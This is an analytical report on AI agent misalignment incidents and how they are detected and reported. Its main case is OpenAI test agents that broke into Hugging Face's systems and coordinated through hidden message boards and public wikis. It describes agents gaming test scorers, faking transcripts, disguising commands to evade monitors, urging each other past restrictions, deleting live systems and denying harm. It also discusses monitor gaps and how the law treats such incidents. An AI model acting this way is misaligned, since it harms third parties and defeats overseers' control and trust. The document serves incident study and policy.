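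OpenAI still hadn't made the connection when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a security tool flagged unusual account activity around Artifactory, and investigators discovered agents breaking into OpenAI's own research systems. They also found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. By the time they contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

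The dated sequence in OpenAI's technical report is a more convincing account of how the company found out than *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026), which says that OpenAI knew nothing until Hugging Face informed it several weeks later. The report is OpenAI's account of its own conduct and deserves some caution, but only eight days passed between the end of the attack and OpenAI's public statement, which is too short for a delay of several weeks. Hugging Face's evidence did help to confirm that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

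The tool raised its alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, but responders only began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 passwords and other secrets and gained control of the machine running one of their containers.

OpenAI's response then went much further than it had two weeks earlier, on 5 July, when it repaired only the service the models had attacked. This time it blocked ExploitGym, shut down the workloads that used the family of models mainly responsible, and locked away copies of those models.

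### What drove the agents

OpenAI identified four patterns of misalignment: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and adopting goals from other agents.

The clearest figures concern the impossible tasks. No OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%. Yet those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Dividing each group's share of the discussion by its number of tasks gives

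(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. This is a very strong association, although it doesn't show that frustration alone sent agents to the board. Agents with easy tasks may simply have finished before they found it. OpenAI also found that agents which used more reasoning were more likely to take part, and an agent with an impossible task has every opportunity to go on reasoning.

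Most of the agents had worked out the flags without solving the tasks properly. They kept going because they assumed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the attack on Hugging Face could not have improved any score.

The two investigations differ slightly on the agents' motive. OpenAI's technical report describes agents looking online for solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. Either way, the behavior was reward hacking, and it was plainly goal-directed, since agents tried one route after another over several days.

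OpenAI also reviewed the training of the main model responsible. Over one training run, the model had tried more often to cheat by probing the surrounding computer systems, and some attempts had earned a reward. The more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had also increased. OpenAI thinks this behaviour spread from legitimate training in which agents learned to work together using an approved tool. If so, fixing Artifactory could not have removed it.

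The fourth pattern appeared when an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent then carried on as if someone with authority had approved the action.

Agents also behaved deceptively, looking for ways to fake or erase parts of their own transcripts, usually to make it look to the scorer as if they had earned the flag honestly. Wijk and colleagues found small successful fakes in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two findings may refer to different copies of the record. The difference matters to anyone using a transcript to work out what an agent did. Wijk and colleagues hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication, so they couldn't comment on it. Both investigations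 found little sign that agents were trying to fool people.

OpenAI also ran the tests without protections that it gives its customers, because it wanted to measure what the models could do at their most capable. When it later repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and control software from its products, the models' tendency to attack the surrounding infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

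### The wiki

While some agents were leaving notes in Artifactory, others were doing much the same on DSEwiki, a public German site for software developers. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade before agents added roughly 17,000 posts, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). On 4 September, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published a report on the site, using its edit history to reconstruct deleted pages.

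Agents first tried to edit a group of German wikis on 11 May and first succeeded on 24 May, according to tbreak's summary of the researchers' findings. Activity rose sharply in June, when agents began to address each other, pool answers and share ways around their restrictions. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that they used 3,700 different names over six weeks. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668* records that agents reportedly made backups to get around a moderator's page deletions.

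These agents had some access to the web, but OpenAI hadn't meant them to write anything there. Ars Technica thought the company was probably testing their hacking abilities. *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes the work as some kind of web research test. That fits better with what researchers later found on other public sites, where agents were working together on a question about cancer statistics in Iowa.

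The researchers also found visits to the wiki from OpenAI's internet addresses on 21 June. The agents' activity stopped after visits linked to the company, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). The simplest explanation is that somebody at OpenAI noticed the problem and ended it. The visits alone don't prove this, because an automated system could have used the same addresses.

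If OpenAI did intervene, it may have dealt with only one site. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers had traced the agents to 12 more by 9 September. The agents made nearly 30 edits to a high school teacher's chemistry wiki between May and July. They also requested a single news page at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times, writing their queries and one user's access key into a log that anyone could read. Exposing the key was a small loss of confidentiality, so even this episode was partly a security issue.

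OpenAI disputed the word "hacking" and said it hadn't reviewed the researchers' report before publication. On 5 September it acknowledged that it had never publicly disclosed what it now calls the "wiki incident". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* reports that the company added it was past time to define "standards for when and how we share misalignment incidents", not just its models' misalignment properties.

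That distinction helps explain the silence. AI companies routinely publish research on a model's general tendencies, such as how often it cheats. If staff regarded the wiki posts as another example of such a tendency, they would have seen no need to announce them immediately and could have written them up later as research. OpenAI hasn't described its internal handling of the wiki in enough detail to confirm this.

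### Which disclosure was faster?

The answer depends on when one starts counting.

| | Hugging Face | Wiki |
|---|---|---|
| Agents began leaving each other messages | 12 May | June, after a first edit on 24 May |
| Earliest sign that OpenAI had noticed | About 26 May | 21 June, if staff made the visits |
| First public account | 16 July, by Hugging Face | 4 September, by outside researchers |
| OpenAI's first public statement | 21 July | 5 September |
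| From earliest sign to OpenAI's statement | About 56 days | 76 days |

OpenAI told the public within a day of connecting its agents with Hugging Face. But that was about eight weeks after the first sighting of the message board, compared with eleven weeks for the wiki. The two delays differed by about three weeks, much less than readers would expect from the headlines.

OpenAI's first statement about Hugging Face was also far from complete. The title of Forlini (2026), *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, indicates that by late July Hugging Face had published a detailed report and OpenAI a list of seven points. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI first explained at a security conference in Las Vegas on 5 August that the behaviour had started in May. The 27 June alert became public only with the technical report, 60 days later.

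The comparison has other weaknesses as a test of which route works better. The Hugging Face attack did more damage, and its victim was a technology company that had already disclosed the attack and was looking for the culprit, so OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet for long. The wiki had a moderator who deleted pages but no security department to issue a statement.

The cases suggest that OpenAI had an established way of announcing a breach of somebody else's computers, but none for announcing that agents had misbehaved without an obvious breach. TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* describes the gap as misalignment that produces neither a security incident nor measurable harm.

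### The framework and the protocol

OpenAI promised two remedies. One concerns what it tells the public about misalignment, and the other what its staff do when they find it.

OpenAI published the public part on 16 September, eleven days after the promise. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets out the company's voluntary system for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases. It covers which examples OpenAI will report, how disclosure works and what each report will include. OpenAI released six reports with it, on behaviour from the previous six months.

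According to Wheatley, agents in those cases invented data, moved files onto the public internet without permission and hid their mistakes. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote itself notes during development that encouraged deception. Several of these cases would have been awkward to submit to a bounty programme, because no attacker was involved and the harm was slight or hard to measure.

Wheatley describes the framework as a way for users to report misalignment. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) instead describes a new process for reporting safety issues internally, which is closer to OpenAI's own description of tracking misalignment "at OpenAI". The difference matters to the programmer whose agent lied about its tests, because a framework for publishing what OpenAI has found doesn't give outsiders a new place to send reports.

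A voluntary framework also lets the company decide which cases deserve attention. OpenAI now recognises events like the wiki as incidents, so a framework would probably have led it to publish something about that one. But a framework can only help with cases that somebody inside the company has noticed and passed on, and the Hugging Face response failed at that stage.

The misalignment escalation and response protocol addresses that failure more directly. OpenAI has published an outline in the technical report, but apparently not the full text. The outline is mostly a list of things the protocol "will" do, and OpenAI is adding it to its existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan. It has four parts:

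- **Triggers:** OpenAI will define which behaviours staff must escalate, according to severity. Its examples include attempts to get around boundaries, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and bypassing another company's security controls.
- **Escalation:** Staff will have a set way to sort and pass on misbehaviour, whether an automatic monitor or an employee detects it.
- **Teams:** The plan will specify which teams must take part in a response, including security and safety.
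- **Decisions:** It will make clear who can pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart.

The late-May sighting and the 27 June discovery would each have met the first two examples of a trigger. After the July outage, the security team could confirm that it had repaired Artifactory, but the outline's equally important rule on restarts would also require someone to have clear authority to decide whether the models were fit to run again.

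OpenAI's monitors, which read a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes down before it acts), now page researchers and security engineers when they detect dangerous behaviour. Under a new rule, responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the default from 27 June, when the test continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it.

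As OpenAI describes it, the 30-minute rule applies to alerts from the chain-of-thought monitors. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July came from more conventional monitoring of computers and networks. The new triggers are supposed to cover "security signals that may indicate misalignment", so the full protocol may cover such alerts too. A responder would still have to recognise a network scan as such a signal.

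OpenAI already had a written process for handling incidents while its agents were building their first message board. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, included a section on detecting, sorting and externally reporting incidents. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Somebody still has to decide to give that order, so faster controls won't help much if people don't use the process.

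### Did the split between teams cause the delay?

OpenAI comes close to blaming the split. It writes that agents' behaviour doesn't always "fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories", and that recognising it can require people from alignment, safety, security and post-training, the later stage of a model's training. The events of late May fit this explanation, since one team had seen the message board but the people who led the response to the July outage didn't know about it.

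But OpenAI hasn't identified the team. If it was a research team, its members may have thought of the notes as an interesting quirk and never considered telling security. Or they may have reported the problem to a manager who did nothing. If it was a security team, the split between security and alignment had little to do with what happened. Each possibility would call for a different reform.

The handling of the 27 June alert is much harder to blame on the split. Security responders had already found the message board and traced it to ExploitGym, so sending the information to the security team wouldn't have solved anything. Yet eight days later, the leaders of the next response still didn't understand what was going on. Either the on-call staff didn't pass the information up, or nobody connected it with the outage.

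A lack of expertise seems a better explanation for the decision that day. A security responder could see that agents were scanning a network, which is normal in a hacking test. Somebody who studied model behaviour might have been more alarmed that agents in separate runs had found each other and were cooperating. This is a guess, and OpenAI has published no account from the staff who made the decision.

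The evidence is strongest for weak monitoring, at least from 8 to 19 July. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not these tests. The agents spent three days inside Hugging Face's production systems, and no alert at OpenAI led anyone to them. OpenAI says its current monitors would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

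That estimate may be somewhat generous, because OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to find this kind of behaviour after the incident, and a monitor will naturally do well on a case its designers have just studied. Alerting responders also doesn't guarantee that they will stop a test. They received a useful alert on 27 June and let the test continue, so better monitoring would also have needed a rule like the 30-minute one.

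There is hardly any evidence about workload. The alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on weekends, when a company is likely to have fewer people on duty, and 5 July was on the Independence Day weekend. OpenAI hasn't published how many responders were working or how many other alerts they had to handle, so we can't tell whether tiredness or workload explains how they responded.

None of the outside investigations can settle the matter, because none examined how OpenAI's teams worked together.

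| Investigation | What it examined | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The whole sequence, including its own response | Poor escalation and missing monitors; it doesn't explain why the late-May sighting went no further |
| Wijk and colleagues | The agents' behaviour, mainly from 7 to 13 July | Reward hacking and cooperation drove the attack; OpenAI's own investigation process was outside their scope |
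| Hugging Face | The intrusion into its own systems | A victim can detect and contain such an attack without knowing its cause |
| The wiki researchers | Public edit histories and visits | The dates of the activity, and signs that OpenAI knew of it in June |

According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to investigate only events from 7 to 13 July. This excluded both the May sighting and the first response to the outage. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although Wijk and colleagues state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. The date restriction matters more here because the most independent evidence covers the days when the attack was under way, after the best chances to prevent it had passed.

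The two incidents together make the strongest case against keeping reports separate. Somebody at OpenAI saw agents leaving messages in Artifactory in late May. Visitors from OpenAI's addresses appeared on the wiki on 21 June, and security responders found the Artifactory board again on 27 June. Taken together, these sightings would have shown within five weeks that agents in unrelated work had learned to set up unauthorised channels, though each could pass for an oddity in one service or test. There is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI compared them before the attack.

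## Can the cause be known when a report arrives?

A company can send attacks to one team and alignment failures to another only if someone can tell them apart when a report arrives. The responders who traced a network scan to OpenAI's agents in June 2026 knew what was happening but misjudged the cause. In other cases, too, the first explanation was wrong or only partly right.

### Misleading first impressions

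Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from servers that were training ROME, an AI agent for software work. Something was probing the internal network, and some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining. According to the project's technical paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), the team first treated this as an ordinary security incident, such as a break-in or a badly configured network.

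The alerts recurred at irregular times across several training runs. The team compared the firewall's timestamps with the training records and found that the odd traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The model's logs showed that the agent had started those actions without being prompted to, and the tasks didn't require them. In one episode it opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection from inside a network that gives an outside computer a way in.

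The matching records are good evidence that the agent produced the traffic, but weaker evidence about why. The paper attributes the traffic to side effects of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. No experiment tested that explanation, so a malicious file in the code the agent was working on remains possible. The firewall data alone would have suggested an intruder, and nobody had noticed anything wrong in the training data before the firewall alert.

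In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok showed what looked like a model failure on the social network X. It kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, even when a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) was published before anyone had explained the behaviour. An update quotes xAI's statement that an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt on 14 May had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI also said the change had bypassed its code review, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

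If that is right, the episode fits the definition of an inside attack in IEC's guide, and retraining the model would have fixed nothing. But the explanation comes from xAI, which had an interest in blaming a rogue change rather than its model. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident in February. xAI later published Grok's prompts, which at least lets outsiders check them for odd instructions in future.

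People sometimes agree on most of the facts but dispute the cause. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers used. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was down for 13 hours, according to a Financial Times report summarised by The Standard.

Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action, and that the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions. According to The Decoder, it also called the involvement of AI tools "a coincidence". Gizmodo replied that a person could have made the same error, but in this case an AI agent did. The Stack, citing the Financial Times, quotes a senior Amazon employee who called this outage and a second alleged one "small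 but entirely foreseeable". Amazon denies that a second event affected its cloud service.

Both explanations of the December outage can be true. The outage wouldn't have happened if Kiro had lacked permission to delete the environment or had chosen a smaller repair. Amazon responded by requiring peer review for access to live systems, which addresses the permission. It doesn't show whether Kiro tends to delete things unnecessarily, which other customers would want to know.

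### Logs and reasoning traces

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that an incident usually has a chain of causes. It groups these into how developers built the system, the circumstances in which it ran, and the agent's own errors of understanding or judgement. To test possible causes, investigators need logs of what the agent saw and did, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. For the leaked arrears list, they would need at least the stranger's full email, the file store's permission settings, and the model version.

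An agent's own account of an incident is unreliable. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt reported incidents and reran them with current models in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna did so in 18 of 49.

A model's reasoning trace, or chain of thought, can be more revealing. If the property company's agent wrote that the list was confidential and then sent it, investigators can probably rule out a simple mix-up. An innocent-looking trace is harder to interpret. In 164 harmful sessions involving two models, Wang and colleagues found that the agent never named the hazard before acting, even in the 64 sessions where a tool had already shown it the hazard. The agents may have failed to understand what they read, or their written reasoning may have left something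 out.

Even a complete transcript doesn't make the decisive step obvious. On one benchmark, AI judges identify it only about 14% of the time, according to *Causal Agent Replay* (Jaineet Shah, 2026). Suppose a customer's message contains a planted order to issue a refund, and an agent obeys. The step that issues the refund only carries out a decision the agent has already made. Shah's method has the agent choose again many times at each step, and looks for the last step where choosing again still changes the outcome. The tests so far use artificial cases with known answers.

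### Rerunning with the suspect text removed

A more direct test is to remove the suspected cause and run the agent again. xAI did this in July 2025, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages for 16 hours. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, the company described "multiple ablations and experiments", meaning it removed parts of Grok's instructions to find which ones caused the behaviour. It identified a few lines, including an instruction not to fear offending "people who are politically correct".

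xAI called the cause "independent of the underlying language model", Wccftech reports. Its owner, Elon Musk, said he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the prompt but that too much "garbage" was coming from the foundation model, according to Maginative (2025). The experiments could show that the lines triggered the posts, but a different model might have followed the same lines without praising Hitler. Separating the two causes would require running the same instructions on another model.

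To apply the test to the leaked arrears list, investigators recreate the agent's mailbox with harmless copies of the files. They run the agent 100 times with the hidden line in the stranger's email and 100 times with neutral text of the same length in its place. The agent sends the list in 60 runs with the line and in 2 without it.

The line therefore raises the rate of leaks by

0.60 − 0.02 = 0.58

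or 58 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 48 to 68. Chance is not a plausible explanation. If the original email contained the line, the probability that the leak would not have happened without it is at least

(0.60 − 0.02) ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.97

provided the reruns resemble the original. That is strong evidence of a successful prompt injection, assuming the logs show that an outsider wrote the line.

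The result doesn't rule out a fault in the model, which ignored the line in 40 runs and might learn to ignore it more often. Models vary a lot in this respect. In replications where the agent read untrusted instructions, Wang and colleagues recorded harm caused by the agent in none of the 138 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 28% of those with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

*AgentSentry* (2026) proposes a defence against prompt injection that replays a step with and without the suspicious text, and with and without the user's real request. If the agent still tries to send the list when the user's request is removed, the suspicious text is clearly causing it to do so.

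The hidden line can't explain the two leaks in the other 100 runs. The agent may have misread the request or pursued a score, a tool may have failed, or the mailbox may contain a second planted line that nobody noticed. Investigators would have to read both leaking runs and change other things one at a time. They would also need more runs, since two leaks in 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.6% to 7%.

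That 2% could easily matter more than the attack. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 enquiries a day and ten contain the hidden line. The expected numbers of leaks are

10 × 0.60 = 6 with the line

9,990 × 0.02 ≈ 200 without it

A security team that blocked the line and closed the case would have found a real attack and prevented about 3% of the leaks.

Reported incidents are similarly lopsided. Wang and colleagues examined 72 incidents that caused harm in ordinary use. Of these, 62 had no attacker and only two were prompt injections. By contrast, 76 of the 89 attacks researchers had demonstrated on products were prompt injections. Public reports are a skewed sample, but they suggest that a team will often be wrong about the cause of agent incidents if it assumes an attacker until it can prove otherwise.

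### How often do reruns find the cause?

Wang and colleagues provide the best evidence so far. They built 108 replications of 96 incidents, almost all with a matched version that lacked only the suspected cause. In one incident, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database. The replication gave agents a set of software tests that wiped the live database when they ran, while the matched version used a temporary database. Current models destroyed the live records in about half of the replication runs and in none of the matched version's runs.

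Across all the replications, five models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs when the suspected cause was present and in at most 1% when it was absent. A replication cost $3.28 on average to build, so a company could afford one for any serious report.

The researchers then reran 208 harmful sessions from the first harmful step, changing one thing at a time. At least one change halved the rate of harm in 118 sessions, or 57%. More than one change did so in 62 of those, so over half of the explained sessions had more than one cause. In another 42 sessions, the agent had seen the hazard and usually went ahead whatever the researchers changed. Someone filling in a report form with space for only one cause would have no good answer for most of these sessions, even after an investigation that few companies would attempt on the first day.

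An attacker's involvement seems easier to establish than the underlying cause. The researchers used AI models to classify the 72 incidents from ordinary use, then had another model classify them again without seeing the earlier labels. The two sets of labels matched in 66 cases on whether an attacker was involved, but in only 55 on the underlying cause.

A rerun may fail only because information about the original incident is missing. In the first round, 51 of the 108 replications produced no harm. Eleven of those needed a detail that the public report had left out, such as whether the product automatically loads images in an agent's reply, and eight of the eleven produced the harm once the researchers supplied it. GPT-5.6-luna didn't repeat Kiro's deletion in any of 30 runs, but public accounts include the harmful command and little of what led up to it. Amazon could run a much better test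 if it kept a record of the session.

### Models that recognise a test

Reruns also assume that the agent behaves as it did originally, but models increasingly recognise tests, as Bengio and colleagues found. If a model recognises a fraction *r* of the reruns and behaves perfectly in those, then

*observed rate* = (1 − *r*) × *actual rate*

With *r* = 0.8, the 2% in the example would mean a true rate of 10%. The comparison can also go wrong if the hidden line resembles a well-known test of prompt injection. The line could alert the model that it is being tested, which would reduce the rate of harm only in the runs that contain the line. Investigators might then conclude that the line was harmless.

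Wang and colleagues also checked whether models remembered the news story behind a replication. They showed three models the opening of each of the 108 replications, and the models named the right incident for only 12. Harm occurred in those 12 about as often as in the rest. This is mildly reassuring, but a model could realise that it is in a test without knowing which incident the test copies.

In 2026, however, OpenAI's tests before deployment missed behaviour that one of its models showed during limited internal use, according to an OpenAI account that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes. OpenAI doesn't attribute this to the model recognising the tests. The tests may have been too short, since the model worked on its own for very long periods. The company then built new tests from the incidents and replayed some of the original environments. A replay of a real session should be harder for a model to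 recognise as a test than an invented scenario, which is another reason to keep complete logs.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

The suspect text may come from another agent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer. An honest agent could write correct code and fail the test, or report the fault. A cheating agent made the faulty test pass against its instructions, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer.

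In the team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted the code. The main results below are for GPT-5.6-luna.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |
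| In a network of 256 agents, no cheating neighbour | 2% |
| In the same networks, at least one cheating neighbour | 44% |

The reviewer had rejected all but one of 172 cheats, so catching a cheat did not stop others from copying it. The label still affected copying, which fell from 96% to 68% when the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

Even without a bad example to follow, 33% of agents in new teams with an empty record cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to a sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that had an empty record and no such sentence.

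Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. When an unlabelled record included one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning reduced that number to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

The habit carried over to a new problem within the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. The difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem.

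These effects are strong, but the setting was narrow. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and one model supplied about 80% of the agents. Claude Opus 5.5 wasn't affected, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it was shown an accepted cheat.

### Is bad influence an attack?

A copied cheat looks very much like a prompt injection in a rerun. Agents usually broke the rule when they could see the teammate's code and rarely did when they couldn't, just as the property company's agent usually leaked the list only when it read the hidden line. *AttriGuard* (2026), another proposed defence, defines prompt injection by what outside text causes an agent to do, not by its wording. That is a sensible way to catch disguised instructions, but it can't show what the text's writer wanted.

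The agents that wrote the cheats in Vaid's teams were trying to pass a test, and nothing suggests that they wanted to change their teammates' behaviour. IEC's definition of an attack requires a deliberate attempt, so calling their influence an attack would stretch the term. The original cheat is better called an alignment failure, and the copying a second one, because the agents that copied it had the same rule in their instructions.

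The shared record is also a vulnerability. An outsider who could write to it could attack the agents by planting a cheat, and they would probably respond in the same way. An agent could do the same to another agent, as when one of OpenAI's agents posted "GO" to another that was hesitating during the Hugging Face break-in. If the first agent meant to get the second past a restriction, the message was both an attack and an alignment failure.

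The right fix depends on the cause. Better training might stop agents from copying cheats, while access controls would stop outsiders from planting them. Vaid recommends labeling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, which would help in either case. It is still unknown whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record would stop the spread.

### What OpenAI's monitors flagged

In March 2026, before that summer's incidents, OpenAI described how it monitored its staff's coding agents. An AI model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reviewed the agents' actions and reasoning after each session and sent suspicious cases to people, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). Over five months, it reviewed tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate testing. No alert reached the highest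 severity. Safety and security staff reviewed the alerts.

That is fewer than one moderate alert in 10,000 sessions. Nobody knows how much misbehaviour the monitor missed, so the alert rate can't be treated as the misbehaviour rate. A review after the session also can't stop an action in progress. The agents were doing ordinary coding work, so the figure is weak evidence of how agents behave in a hacking test.

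The monitor looked for behaviour that conflicted with the user's intent or the company's security and compliance rules, so it could flag a session before anyone knew the cause. Some of what it found would have been hard to assign to either team at first. Agents had disguised commands to get past monitors, and some had tried to prompt-inject their own users, which would look like an outside attack in a log.

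## Do laws and vulnerability catalogues draw the same line?

The new AI laws mostly don't distinguish incidents by cause. They list stolen models alongside misbehaving ones, and a company's duty to report depends mainly on how much harm resulted. Security catalogues still require a weakness that somebody could exploit, so they exclude most alignment failures. An alignment failure that a company catches before it hurts anyone can fall outside both the laws and the catalogues.

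### California and New York

The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) applies to developers of "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations. Since January 2026, these developers have had to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or copies them out, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
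- A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, "causing death or bodily injury".
- A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A security team would normally handle stolen weights, and an alignment team would handle a deceptive model. Under SB 53, the developer must report both kinds of incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The reporting form must cover the date, what happened, why the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model, but it doesn't have to cover the cause.

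The definition of catastrophic risk also mixes the two fields. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers a model that helps somebody make a weapon, carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user, and only the first of these requires a human with bad intentions.

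A thief could copy the weights of a frontier model, and the developer wouldn't have to tell California until somebody got hurt. This was a deliberate choice. An analysis from the California Legislature says the bill was amended to limit some categories to incidents that result in harm. The change spares the state many minor reports, but it makes less sense for stolen weights, because nobody can take them back once the thief has a copy.

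Deception is the only kind of incident that a developer may have to report before any harm occurs. The law exempts deception during a test designed to elicit it, which is sensible, because otherwise the developers that tested most carefully would have the most to report.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in March 2026, uses the same four kinds of incident and the same computing threshold as California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, compared with 15 days in California. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley.

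New York's reporting period also starts earlier, when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. A company therefore can't put off its report until it has finished investigating. That could matter a good deal for incidents like ROME's cryptocurrency mining, whose source took time to trace.

Both laws could miss a capable model trained with less computing power. California's Department of Technology must advise by 1 January 2027 on whether to update the definition of a frontier model.

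### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice, sets out one way to comply. Its drafters expected these duties to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

| Deadline for the first report | What the model's involvement led to |
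|---|---|
| 2 days | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| 5 days | A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the copying of model weights |
| 10 days | A person's death |
| 15 days | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights |

The time runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough.

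The five-day category covers "(self-)exfiltration" of weights, which the code defines as access or transfer by an unauthorised actor or "by the model itself". A model that copies out its own weights has therefore caused a cybersecurity breach, even with no attacker and no injury. The code's definition of insider threats also names AI models, whereas IEC's definition of an inside attack could cover them but did not name them.

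The code defines deception broadly enough to include a model that recognises a test and deliberately underperforms, but doesn't list deception as a serious incident. So in Europe a developer would have to report a model that copied its weights, even if nobody was hurt. In California the developer would have to report it only if the model had also deceived them and shown a greater catastrophic risk. Deception without any copying might require a report in California but not in Europe.

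The code sensibly lets companies report an incident before they know its cause. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the model, the known chain of events and the company's response. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks. It can leave its root cause analysis for a final report, due 60 days after it has resolved the incident. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that companies must report what they know and record what they don't. They needn't classify the cause as an attack or an alignment failure in the first week, when many would get it wrong.

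These deadlines wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI discovered its agents' involvement on 19 and 20 July, so if the code covered those agents, a first report would have been due around 24 July. The notes that agents left in Artifactory in May had caused none of the listed harms, so they probably wouldn't have required a report.

### Article 73

Article 73 of the AI Act separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents to the national authority where the incident occurred. The qualifying harms are much the same as in the code, except that Article 73 has no category for cybersecurity breaches. Providers have 15 days to report in most cases, 10 after a death and two after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

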